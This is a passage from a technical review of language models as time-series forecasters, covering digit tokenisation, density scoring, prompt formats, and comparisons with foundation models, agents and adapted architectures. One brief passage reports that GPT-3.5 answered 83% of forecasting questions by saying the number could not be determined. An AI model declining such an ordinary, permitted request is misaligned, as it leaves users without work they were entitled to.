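On a series of Australian wine sales, putting spaces between digits made GPT-3's forecasts more accurate because it forced one token per digit. LLaMA-2 already splits numbers into digits, so the spaces made its forecasts worse by lengthening the input and making it less like the model's training text. The spaces did not help GPT-4 either, and Gruver and colleagues list its tokeniser among the reasons that it forecast less accurately than GPT-3.

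Singh and Strouse tested how grouping digits into tokens affects addition. They gave GPT-3.5 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. Without commas, the tokeniser grouped digits from the left, and accuracy was 75.6%. Adding commas forced it to group them from the right, and accuracy was 97.8%. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas does not explain the difference. Most errors came from problems whose answer had more digits than either input. On those, accuracy with left grouping fell to about 8%, probably because the answer's tokens no longer lined up with those of the inputs.

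The same problem arises when a series grows past a power of ten. If a series rises from 998 to 1,002, left grouping keeps 998 as one token but splits 1,002 into 100 and 2. Right grouping splits 1,002 into 1 and 002, so the last token still holds the last three digits. Singh and Strouse tested addition rather than forecasting, though, and found that the gap narrowed in larger models.

Current models still split numbers into tokens differently, so a user has to check which format suits each one. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models give each digit its own token. Arcee's Trinity Large groups digits from the right, a choice that the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) bases on Singh and Strouse's findings. Anthropic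 does not show where Claude's tokens begin and end, but it offers a tool that estimates how many tokens a text contains. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), counts from two Claude models fit groups of three digits from the left, with a separate token for a space before a number. If Claude does split numbers this way, LLMTime's spaces would probably add clutter, as they did for LLaMA-2.

Another option is to give each value a single token. *TOKON* (Yang, 2025) rescales every value to a whole number from 0 to 999, each of which is one token for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On hourly household electricity data, this reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of MSE) by 8% to 19%, depending on the prompt. It also makes the input two to three times shorter. However, values that round to the same whole number become identical.

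It is hard to tell how much of any such gain comes from the tokens themselves because, as Xu and colleagues point out, studies often change the number format, the prompt and the model together. They suggest keeping the model fixed. They also suggest asking it to reproduce its input, to test whether it misreads the history or reads it correctly but cannot extend it. Regular tokens may not be enough, because the vectors that represent them inside the model need not reflect numerical order or distance. *Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (2026) replaces the usual digit vectors with ones calculated from the number's value, and reports better forecasts on five benchmarks that combine series with text.

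### From digit probabilities to a density

Sampled futures are enough to calculate CRPS. Gruver and colleagues also score forecasts by log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. This requires converting the model's token probabilities into a density over numbers.

The conversion works because each digit narrows the range. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) describes the first digit as a choice among ten wide bins and each later digit as a choice among ten narrower bins inside the previous one. For a rescaled outcome of 0.37, if the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.2 and then gives 7 a probability of 0.1, the bin from 0.37 to 0.38 has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

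In general, numbers with *n* decimals in base *B* fall into bins of width $B^{-n}$. If bin *k* has probability $p_k$ and this probability is spread evenly across the bin, the density is the probability divided by the width:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_k}{B^{-n}} = p_k B^n \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \log p(x) = \log p_k + n \log B$$

With *n* = 2, *B* = 10 and $p_k$ = 0.02, the density is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit of *x*, and this bin is 0.01 units wide.

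This is the density of the rescaled value. Returning to the original units adds a change-of-scale term:

$$\log p(z) = \log p_k + n \log B + \log\left|\frac{dx}{dz}\right|$$

For the shop, *x* = (*z* − 100)/800, so *dx*/*dz* is 1/800. The density is therefore 2/800 = 0.0025 per unit of sales, and its logarithm is −5.99. Without the factor of 1/800, a user could improve the score just by choosing a different scale.

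The model also gives some probability to words and symbols that cannot be part of a number. LLMTime sets these probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For GPT-3 this was an approximation, because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each step. The first digits of a number don't show where it ends. Without a decimal point, `3 7` is 0.37, but it is also the beginning of `3 7 0`, which is 3.70. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, therefore include the probability of a marker that ends the number. If that marker has a probability of 0.8 after `3 7`, the bin's probability is 0.016 instead of 0.02. Liu, Boullé and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling every series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, so all numbers have the same length.

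Digit probabilities can represent distributions with several peaks. If a machine's next reading is equally likely to be near 0.2 (off) or near 0.8 (on), a model can give 2 and 8 a probability of about one half each as the first digit after the decimal point, and the other digits almost none. A normal distribution fitted to the same readings would peak near 0.5, where the reading almost never falls. Requeima and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B data from a process with two branches, and the model's forecasts also had two peaks.

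Gruver and colleagues tested the digit format without text pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on 200 samples, written as digits, from each of several skewed or heavy-tailed distributions. The model matched or beat standard methods for estimating densities. The flexibility to fit such distributions therefore comes from writing numbers as digits and doesn't require knowledge of language.

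More digits are not always better. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, derive the expected squared error of a density that a model learns from *N* examples using *k* binary digits:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}$$

Here *f* is the true density and *f′* is its slope. The first term is the error from treating the density as flat within each bin. Narrower bins reduce this error but increase the second term, because each bin contains fewer examples. For 16,384 examples from a bell-shaped distribution, the best choice was about five binary digits, or 32 bins. The formula does not directly apply to a prompted model, which is not fitted to examples in this way, but using LLMTime involves a similar tradeoff because extra decimals use up context.

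### The original results

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on three groups of datasets in 2023. It had the best or second-best overall mean absolute error (MAE) in each group.

| Benchmark | What they tested | Language models | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darts | 8 single series | GPT-3, LLaMA-2 70B | Last 20% of each series |
| Monash | 19 of 30 datasets | GPT-3, LLaMA-2 70B | The archive's standard horizons |
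| Informer | 5 datasets with many series each | LLaMA-2 70B | Last 96 or 192 steps of each series |

The probabilistic results were stronger. On Darts, LLMTime had better log likelihood and CRPS than ARIMA and several neural networks on almost every series. These series are short, which suits LLMTime because it can take in only a short history, and is a disadvantage for neural networks that must learn from a single series. The Darts baselines also did not include seasonal naive or Theta.

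Cost limited the other two tests. The Monash test used only datasets with few enough series to be affordable, and each history and forecast had to fit in the context window. On the Informer datasets, the researchers skipped GPT-3 because of the expense and forecast only the final stretch of each series. Each stretch contains many values, but they all come from the same few days or weeks, so an unusual period could change the ranking. LLMTime was the best method on some Informer datasets and the worst on others, so its overall ranking is a poor guide to how it would do on any particular dataset. Compared with the other methods, it did slightly worse over 192 steps than over 96.

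These results showed that an unchanged text model could produce competitive forecasts, which was surprising at the time, but they are weaker evidence that it was the best forecaster available.

### Does tuning fit the zero-shot label?

For GPT-3 on the Darts series, Gruver and colleagues chose α, β and the number of decimals separately for each series. They held back the end of the known history, usually a stretch as long as the test period, and calculated the probability the model assigned to those values given everything before them. They tried all 32 combinations of four α values, four β values and two levels of precision, and kept the best.

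This did not use the test values, and the language model's parameters never changed, so it counts as zero-shot as defined here, though not under a stricter definition in which nothing is estimated from the target series. The comparison with ARIMA is still fair, since ARIMA's settings were chosen from the same history. But "without any training" is not quite accurate, because part of the forecaster was fitted to each series. The results from LLaMA-2 70B and from GPT-3 on Monash are cleaner evidence because the researchers used fixed settings.

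Yang chose TOKON's scale by running GPT-4o-mini on 100 series from the target dataset and comparing the forecasts with the actual outcomes. Although this sets only one number, fitting it to outcomes from the target dataset is closer to training than to zero-shot use.

Rescaling may also discard useful information. A temperature of 35 degrees loses its meaning when it is rescaled to 0.82, so Requeima and colleagues leave values in their original units. With LLaMA-2 7B on weather data, their method had lower errors than LLMTime. However, it also gives the model the time of each observation, so keeping the original units may not explain the difference. In their tests on artificial data, accuracy fell when values covered a wider range or included negative numbers, which supports some rescaling.

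### Putting the task into words

LLMTime's prompt for GPT-3 contains only numbers. A year earlier, *PromptCast* (Xue and Salim, 2022) had turned forecasting into question answering. Its prompt is a sentence giving the dates, the place and 15 daily values, such as temperatures, followed by a question about the next day's value. A program extracts the number from the model's reply. The data cover temperatures in 110 cities, electricity use by 50 customers and visits to 324 places.

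Xue and Salim use "zero-shot" to mean transfer between datasets. They fine-tuned a language model on two of the three datasets and tested it on the third. The language models transferred far better than neural networks that took plain numbers. On temperatures, the best language model had an RMSE of 6.9, compared with 45.5 for the best numerical network. But repeating yesterday's temperature did slightly better, with an RMSE of 6.7. On visits, the language model did beat the simple baselines.

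Without fine-tuning, the question format worked badly. Xue and Salim put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and 83% of its replies about visits contained no usable forecast, often because it replied that the number could not be determined. The numbers it did give were usually just the average of the input. Training for conversation may lead a model to decline questions about the future, which is less likely to happen when the prompt is only a list of digits.

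Xue and Salim also removed parts of the prompt and fine-tuned again. For Bart, one of their language models, the RMSE on electricity rose from 527 to 604 when they removed the dates and other details. It rose only to 612 when they also removed the sentences and left a list of numbers. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra information, perhaps the day of the week, rather than the wording.

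Gruver and colleagues found that LLMTime was clearly more accurate than PromptCast's format on the Darts datasets, using the same language models without fine-tuning. PromptCast puts the numbers in sentences, but the version tested also lacked LLMTime's rescaling and digit spacing, so the comparison does not show that the sentences reduce accuracy.

*LSTPrompt* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the model instructions in words. The prompt tells it to divide the horizon into a short-term part, forecast from recent values and trends, and a long-term part, forecast from cycles and overall statistics. It also tells the model to "take a deep breath" every few steps (every five for daily share prices, for example), which is meant to make the model reconsider its approach.

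LSTPrompt had a lower MAE than LLMTime in all 12 benchmark comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 13.0 against 49.0 on monthly airline passengers. However, LSTPrompt ran on GPT-4 and LLMTime on a version of GPT-3.5, so the model may account for part of the gap. LLMTime was also a weak baseline here, with a higher error than ARIMA on all four Darts series tested. A fairer test used the same model with different prompts on Alphabet's share price, where the two instructions together reduced the average error by 47% compared with a basic prompt. This test covered only one company's shares, and the researchers used the same data to compare different intervals between breaths.

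LSTPrompt also includes the dataset's name in the prompt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that names and descriptions could leak information to the model. For example, the airline series appears in many forecasting textbooks, so its name might help a model recall the values it is supposed to predict.

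## How well do prompted language models forecast, and do abler ones do better?

Given only numbers, prompted language models can beat a seasonal naive forecast over short horizons and sometimes beat ARIMA. But in the best recent tests, they lose to time-series foundation models and even to linear models fitted only to the context. More capable language models tend to make smaller errors on clean series, though not consistently. Some of the most impressive recent results come from models that also receive text or forecasting tools, which tests different abilities from forecasting with numbers alone.

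### Against models that need only the context

LLMTime did well in 2023 partly because it was compared with weak baselines. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer language models and stronger baselines. With LLaMA-3.1 70B, LLMTime was about as accurate as Autoformer and FEDformer, two older neural networks, but less accurate than recent ones such as iTransformer and TimeMixer.

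Those networks had trained on each dataset's history. A more telling baseline was a linear model that learned only from the context given to the language model. It predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. To get enough examples from a context of 384 values, the researchers slid a window along it and fitted the model to predict 96 values from the 96 before them, which gave 193 overlapping examples per series. The table shows the MAE over the last 192 steps of each dataset for two such models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, and for GPT-4o and two conventional methods.

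| Forecaster | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with LLMTime's prompt | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS (a neural network) | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o beat N-BEATS on all three datasets and ARIMA on two, but both linear models beat GPT-4o on all three. The linear models had a small advantage because each learned a single set of weights from all the series in a dataset (7 in ETTm2 and 21 in the weather data), while GPT-4o forecast each series separately. Even including training, the linear models needed less computing time than LLMTime with the small LLaMA-2 7B.

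A single final stretch could be unusual, so Park and colleagues also forecast the main variable of each dataset over the whole test period. GPT-4o still had higher error on all three datasets, and the gap widened on ETTm2, where its error was 0.339 against 0.139 for RLinear-S. The comparison lacks a naive forecast, which matters most for exchange rates, where hardly anything beats one. GPT-4o's higher error there probably means that it predicted spurious movements, not that the linear models found a real pattern.

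### Does noise break the forecasts or improve them?

Park and colleagues attribute much of the language models' difficulty with forecasting to noise. GPT-4's forecasts were perfect on artificial series such as a rising sine wave. Its errors grew sharply when they added random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to series scaled between 0 and 1. They then corrupted eight real series in several ways. The table shows the MAE for two kinds of corruption, Gaussian noise and missing values.

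| Forecaster | Original series | Gaussian noise | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.912 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.948 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.846 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.711 |

The linear model's error barely changed, but the language models varied a great deal. Gaussian noise raised the error of LLaMA-3 8B by 43% and that of GPT-4 by 5%, while LLaMA-2 7B did slightly better with the noise. The missing-value test is harsher than it sounds, because it replaced values with a constant, often zero, where LLMTime would normally write `NaN`, so a model that treats the constant as real data is forecasting from false values.

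Smoothing the series before forecasting gave mixed results. One filter reduced GPT-4o's error on ETTm2 from 0.232 to 0.200 and also reduced it on weather data, but slightly increased it on exchange rates.

In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make several copies of the context and deliberately add different random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation equal to a small fraction α of the series' own. The language model continues each copy in LLMTime's format, and the forecast is the median of the continuations.

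Adding noise reduced LLMTime's MAE on all eight Darts series, for example from 0.075 to 0.044 on monthly airline passengers, and by 45% on a series of Istanbul traffic. But these results use whichever noise level gave the lowest error on each benchmark, which a forecaster could not know in advance. The results for fixed levels are more informative. Yin and colleagues tried five levels with nine language models on ETTh2, and noise helped in 42 of the 45 combinations. The gains were erratic, however. For GPT-4 they were 23%, −2%, 11%, 29% and 3% as the noise increased, which looks more like chance variation on a short test than a smooth effect of noise.

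To rule out memorised answers, they also tested the method with GPT-3.5 on series that could not have been in the model's training data. Some were draws from Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose smoothness and periodicity depend on a formula called a kernel. Across six kernels, adding noise reduced LLMTime's error by 7% to 17%. Even without the added noise, LLMTime beat ARIMA on every kernel, with an MAE of 0.089 to 0.119 against ARIMA's 0.114 to 0.171. The neural networks in the comparison had errors of about 0.75 to 1.14, too large to make them a useful baseline.

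The other new series were share indexes from mid-2025. On hourly Dow Jones values from May to July, LLMTime's MAE was 0.017 with added noise and 0.020 without it, compared with 0.033 for ARIMA. On four days of minute-by-minute values of the SZ300 index, the MAEs were 0.003, 0.011 and 0.006 in the same order, so LLMTime without noise did worse than ARIMA. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models probably understand the patterns in the data. The results are evidence against memorisation, but share indexes have few patterns to understand. The comparison also omits the natural baseline, the last observed value, and every time-series foundation model. The version published in 2026 reports consistent gains on further new real-world datasets.

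The two findings mostly do not conflict. Park and colleagues corrupted a series once and compared the resulting forecast with one from the original. Yin and colleagues corrupted a series many times, usually more gently, and combined the forecasts. Both results would follow if a forecast depends too much on the exact digits in the prompt. Adding 0.001 to 0.499 gives 0.500, which hardly changes the value but changes every digit from `4 9 9` to `5 0 0`. One such change can make a forecast much less accurate, but taking the median of forecasts from many differently corrupted copies cancels some of the errors caused by particular digits. Park and colleagues also took the median of five forecasts, but all five came from the same corrupted series, so the median could not remove the effect of the noise.

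This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly. A good test would fix the noise level in advance and compare forecasts from the noisy copies with an equal number from the unchanged series. Yin and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question either, because its key inequality concerns the signed difference between forecast and target, which can fall while the error grows. The evidence that the choice of perturbation matters is better. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that changes designed to mislead LLMTime and other forecasters did much more damage than random noise.

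### Newer models on numbers alone

Few recent studies test language models on purely numerical series, and there seem to be no broad tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The newest broad comparison, *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 10,000 stretches of data from 20 GIFT-Eval datasets. The table gives each model's MASE relative to seasonal naive when given only the history.

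| Forecaster | Short horizon | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

Both language models beat seasonal naive over short horizons and lost to it over longer ones. Two other foundation models, Moirai-2 and Toto-2, scored about the same as the two in the table. The foundation models' lead is more impressive because Liu, Yan and colleagues tested only on stretches of data where several leading foundation models had all made large errors.

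Part of the difficulty over longer horizons was producing the right number of values, which could be several hundred. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 40% of medium and long forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2%. The researchers cut off extra values and padded short answers, so those scores reflect both forecasting skill and the ability to produce a list of the right length, which a program could enforce. Over short horizons, almost every answer had the right length, and GPT-5.6 Sol's error was still 11% to 15% higher than the errors of the four foundation models.

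*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower test with slightly newer models. One experiment uses progress curves, which record the best score an AI research agent has reached so far on a task. Given only the early part of one curve, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat a forecast that repeats the last value. LC-PFN, a specialised curve-fitting network, did not beat it either. These curves stay flat for long stretches and jump occasionally, so the last value is hard to beat, and the result is weak evidence against the language models in particular.

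The original LLMTime method has also fallen behind. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 forecasting systems on 25 datasets, and LLMTime had the worst average rank. Its MASE was 1.67, against 0.99 for Chronos. Many of the other systems used information beyond the series' past values, but Chronos did much better than LLMTime without it.

### Does forecasting improve with general ability?

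Gruver and colleagues argued in 2023 that abler models forecast better. They compared LLMTime's accuracy with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects, for eleven base models (trained only to continue text): four versions of GPT-3, four of LLaMA and three of LLaMA-2. Models with higher MMLU scores had better CRPS and log likelihood on the Darts series.

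The correlation is suggestive, but it is based on only eight series and three model families. Within a family, the model with the higher MMLU score is usually also larger, so size could improve both MMLU and forecasting scores even if the two tasks don't draw on a shared ability.

Two results did not fit the pattern of more capable models forecasting better. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 at language tasks but had a clearly worse CRPS. The chat versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations, also forecast much worse than their base versions. Among the chat models, however, the larger and more capable ones still did better than the smaller ones.

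Gruver and colleagues suggest two causes for GPT-4's poor result besides its tokeniser. The first is that OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities that LLMTime uses to choose its settings. The second is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, can damage calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, its 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. A model that puts too much probability on one continuation will produce ranges that are too narrow, and CRPS penalises this.

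The LLaMA-2 results help to separate these causes. The chat and base versions share a tokeniser, and anyone can run both and read their probabilities, so neither the tokeniser nor a restricted interface can explain the gap between them. That leaves the chat training, or possibly how the prompt interacts with it. For GPT-4, all three causes remain possible.

Later results suggest that GPT-4's disadvantage lay mainly in its uncertainty estimates or in that particular setup. Calibration matters less for point forecasts, and GPT-4's were more accurate than GPT-3.5's. On the eight original series in the noise experiments, GPT-4 had an MAE of 0.696, compared with 0.825 for GPT-3.5 and 0.673 for GPT-4o. The earlier comparison was with GPT-3, a different model from GPT-3.5, but these results show that a chat model can forecast better than a less capable predecessor.

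The same experiments support the general trend on clean data. LLaMA-3 8B did much better than LLaMA-2 7B, and the larger LLaMA models did better than the smaller ones. But these gains only brought the language models level with a linear model, DLinear-S. GPT-4o's MAE was 5% lower than DLinear-S's, and its MSE was slightly higher. With Gaussian noise added, the ranking changed, and LLaMA-3 8B did worst in the group.

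Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Temperature controls how random a language model's choices are, and reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 more than doubled GPT-4o's error on ETTm2, from 0.232 to 0.526. A ranking of models at one setting may therefore partly reflect which models that setting suits.

Among recent models, general ability poorly predicts forecasting skill. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven language models on 682 records of AI training runs. Each model received the first 20% of a curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and forecast the rest. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced error compared with repeating the last known value, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. On the fine-tuning runs, where the curve is usually a smoothly falling loss, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.65. On the noisy reward curves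 of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 led with 0.43, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value.

Specialised training can apparently make up for a lack of general ability on the smooth curves, which are easier to forecast. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model with 2 billion parameters on 918 other runs, and it matched Claude Opus 5 on the loss curves. On rewards, it never beat a forecast that repeated the last value.

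A fairer test of whether forecasting skill rises with general ability would compare many base models with the same tokeniser on series recorded after all of them were trained. Nobody seems to have published such a test with current models. Results from adapted models are not a substitute, since using a stronger language model inside a trained forecaster has not reliably improved its forecasts.

### Does reasoning help?

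Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has greatly improved their performance in mathematics. Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, tested whether it also improves forecasting. Their system, TimeReasoner, prompts DeepSeek-R1 to reason towards a forecast from the values in their original units, their timestamps and a description of the data.

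TimeReasoner had the lowest MSE on five of ten datasets and tied for the lowest on a sixth. Its competitors were mostly neural networks trained on the same data. TimeReasoner did best on air quality and wind, and worst on hospital patients' vital signs, where its MSE was 57% higher than that of the best network, PatchTST. It beat LLMTime on all ten datasets. On ETTh1, for example, its MSE was 5.4 and LLMTime's was 10.6.

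These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. TimeReasoner also received dates and text that LLMTime did not, and as with LSTPrompt, these could help a model recall the values of old public datasets. Wang and colleagues tested a random sample of forecasts for each dataset and did not compare TimeReasoner with a seasonal naive forecast or a time-series foundation model.

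A later comparison by some of the same researchers, in *CastWorld*, was less favourable to TimeReasoner, which had a MASE of 1.06. This was slightly better than PatchTST's 1.10, but PatchTST had the better average rank. Chronos had a lower error than both, at 0.99, and the older and simpler PromptCast scored 1.01.

When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe its approach before forecasting, its MAE rose on all three datasets, from 0.232 to 0.282 on ETTm2 and by less on the others. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so training a model to reason might still improve its forecasts. The cleanest experiment would compare one model with reasoning on and off, using the same prompt.

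Reasoning probably has only a modest effect on forecasts. It should help when a series combines several rules that a model has to work out, such as a growing trend with a cycle on top. But it can do little about random variation, and a few hundred values of electricity demand are difficult to analyse in words, so running a calculation is a better option for them.

### Using text about the series

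A prompt can include information that a model couldn't get from past sales, such as a shop's plan to close for two weeks in March. To use this information, the model must understand the text and work out its effect on the numbers, which is a different skill from extending a pattern.

*Context is Key*, a benchmark by Williams and colleagues, pairs time series with text needed to forecast them well. According to Park and colleagues, models that use relevant text clearly outperform purely numerical ones on this benchmark. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts under interventions, found that frontier language models beat foundation models designed to accept additional variables, even when those variables took values that had not occurred before.

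GIFT-Eval-CTX measures the last step of this process, turning known facts about the future into numbers. It summarises what actually happened as a short list of effects, such as a rise of a certain size between steps 20 and 35, or the highest and lowest values in the horizon. With this list, GPT-5.6 Sol's relative MASE fell from 0.953 to 0.565, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 1.109 to 0.781.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.565 is far below the best foundation model's 0.780, but the foundation models did not get the list of hints. Since the list came from the outcome itself, the gain measures how well a language model can follow accurate hints, not whether it could have predicted their content. Hints about local events cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by about two thirds on series with a lasting change of level, but by only 6% on series with a change in the seasonal pattern, probably because such a change requires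 adjusting many cycles consistently.

Zhao and colleagues tested forecasting with text that was available before the outcome. They trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the model from step 150 on. This was after the first 20% of training, so the early curves showed no sign of the change. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

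The 36 correct answers are not fully independent, because every pair differed by the same code change. A model that made the single judgment that this change was harmful would get all 36 right. The predicted size of the effect is better evidence that the model understood what the change would do.

Text can also make a forecast worse. On reinforcement-learning runs, the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 0.33 to 0.43, but on fine-tuning runs they lowered it by 0.19. On the progress curves of research agents, the description and settings increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%. A plausible reason is that the model adjusts its forecast to fit the description, even though most descriptions contain nothing specific about how the series will continue.

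Familiarity with the subject may explain why language models do so well on loss curves. On the pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 and LC-PFN 0.66, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 scored no more than 0.46. The ranking on GIFT-Eval-CTX is the reverse. Many public texts discuss how training loss falls, and each forecaster had only a short stretch of a curve with no seasonal pattern. Prior information about the usual shape of such curves is therefore an advantage, but it would not help with forecasting road traffic.

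### Writing code and calling a forecasting tool

An agent is a language model that can take several steps, such as running code, looking up information or calling another program. If a program it calls forecasts well, the system can forecast well even if the language model cannot continue a series itself.

Salesforce's MoiraiAgent gets a forecast from the foundation model Moirai-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol then writes code to adjust that forecast according to text hints. On GIFT-Eval-CTX, MoiraiAgent reached a relative MASE of 0.497, compared with 0.565 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone with the same hints. Its advantage grew from about 5% over short horizons to 23% over long ones, partly because Moirai-2 always returns the right number of values. When there are no hints, Liu, Yan and colleagues give MoiraiAgent the same score as Moirai-2, since the language model has nothing to add.

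Pan and colleagues found a similar benefit. Their agent, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the lowest MASE of the 24 systems they compared, 0.83 against 0.99 for Chronos. It could look up weather, events and similar past cases, and request forecasts from four foundation models, including a version of Chronos. When the researchers removed some of its tools, they left all four models in place, so they did not test how well the agent forecasts without them. Two other agents with tools, TimeCopilot and TimeSeriesScientist, did worse than Chronos, scoring 1.29 and 1.42.

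Agents also make poor use of the chance to revise their forecasts. Pan and colleagues ran 15 language models in the same agent system, and 12 of them looked for more information after their first forecast in fewer than a quarter of cases. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest, revised its forecast in 19 of 48 tasks, and in 4 of those it submitted a revision worse than its first forecast.

General-purpose tools may help language models less than a forecasting model does. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to twenty turns with Python and the files of a training run. The models fitted curves and read the code, but their scores rose by at most 0.11, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. By contrast, adding the complete curves of three similar past runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%, a large gain that comes from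 better evidence rather than a greater ability to extrapolate.

Forecasting events is a different task from extending a series of numbers. Predicting whether a government will fall by June, for example, means giving a probability, and a good answer depends on finding and weighing news and other evidence. Language models have become strong at this. In a survey, Xu and colleagues report that systems which retrieve evidence and reason about it have approached human accuracy on selected sets of questions. They also find that current evidence does not establish any advantage for language models over specialised models in extending a series of numbers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of event forecasting, also treats the two as separate problems. A model could improve at judging political news without getting any better at forecasting next week's electricity demand from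 past values.

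## Does a language model built into a trained forecaster help it transfer?

An adapted language model receives a series as vectors rather than digits, which avoids the tokenisation problems of prompted models. But its trained outer layers can forecast by themselves, so when the system does well, it is hard to tell whether the language model contributed.

The evidence so far suggests that a built-in language model helps modestly. Frozen text-trained weights are more useful for forecasting than frozen random ones, but training the same network on time series usually works about as well or better. The largest gains on unseen datasets come from an experiment that also gave the model a written description of each dataset.

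### From patches to a forecast

The pipeline starts by normalising the context. It subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, so that electricity demand and page views arrive on the same scale. It then cuts the series into patches. Zhang, Feng and Li (2025), in *From Text to Time?*, for example, cut 672 values into seven patches of 96, so with hourly data each patch covers four days. The input layer turns each patch $p_i$ into a vector $e_i$, which has 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2. The language model processes these vectors as if they were tokens of text, and the output layer maps the resulting vectors $h_i$ to a forecast on the original scale. If the layers at both ends are linear, the whole system is

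$$e_i = W_{\text{in}}\,p_i \qquad (h_1,\dots,h_N)=\text{LM}(e_1,\dots,e_N) \qquad \hat{y}=\mu+\sigma\,W_{\text{out}}\,[h_1,\dots,h_N]$$

Deleting the language model makes each $h_i$ equal to $e_i$, and the forecast becomes a weighted sum of past values. This linear forecaster is much like the ones that beat GPT-4o in Park and colleagues' tests, so we shouldn't be surprised if it forecasts well.

Three designs have received most of the scrutiny. GPT4TS is another name for OneFitsAll.

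| | GPT4TS | Time-LLM | CALF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 | Llama-7B | GPT-2 |
| Frozen | Attention and feed-forward layers | The whole language model | The original weights |
| Trained inside the language model | Positional embeddings and normalisation layers | Nothing | Small added matrices (low-rank adapters) and positional embeddings |
| Input | Patches | Patches rewritten as mixtures of word vectors | One token for each variable in the dataset |
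| Text prompt | No | Yes | No |

The GPT4TS method is still in use. *MLLM4TS* (Liu, Heshmati and colleagues, 2025) kept the same layers frozen and added an image of the series, drawn as a line plot, as a second input.

Time-LLM does more to make a series resemble text. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, first compress the language model's vocabulary into a much smaller set of "text prototypes", each a learned combination of word vectors. An attention layer then compares every patch with every prototype:

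$$Z=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries *Q* come from the patches, the keys *K* and values *V* come from the prototypes, and *d* is the length of each query. The layer replaces each patch with a weighted average of transformed prototypes, with the most weight on those that match the patch best. Jin and colleagues illustrate the prototypes with phrases such as "short up" and "steady down", but the training does not require a prototype to have a meaning that a person would recognise.

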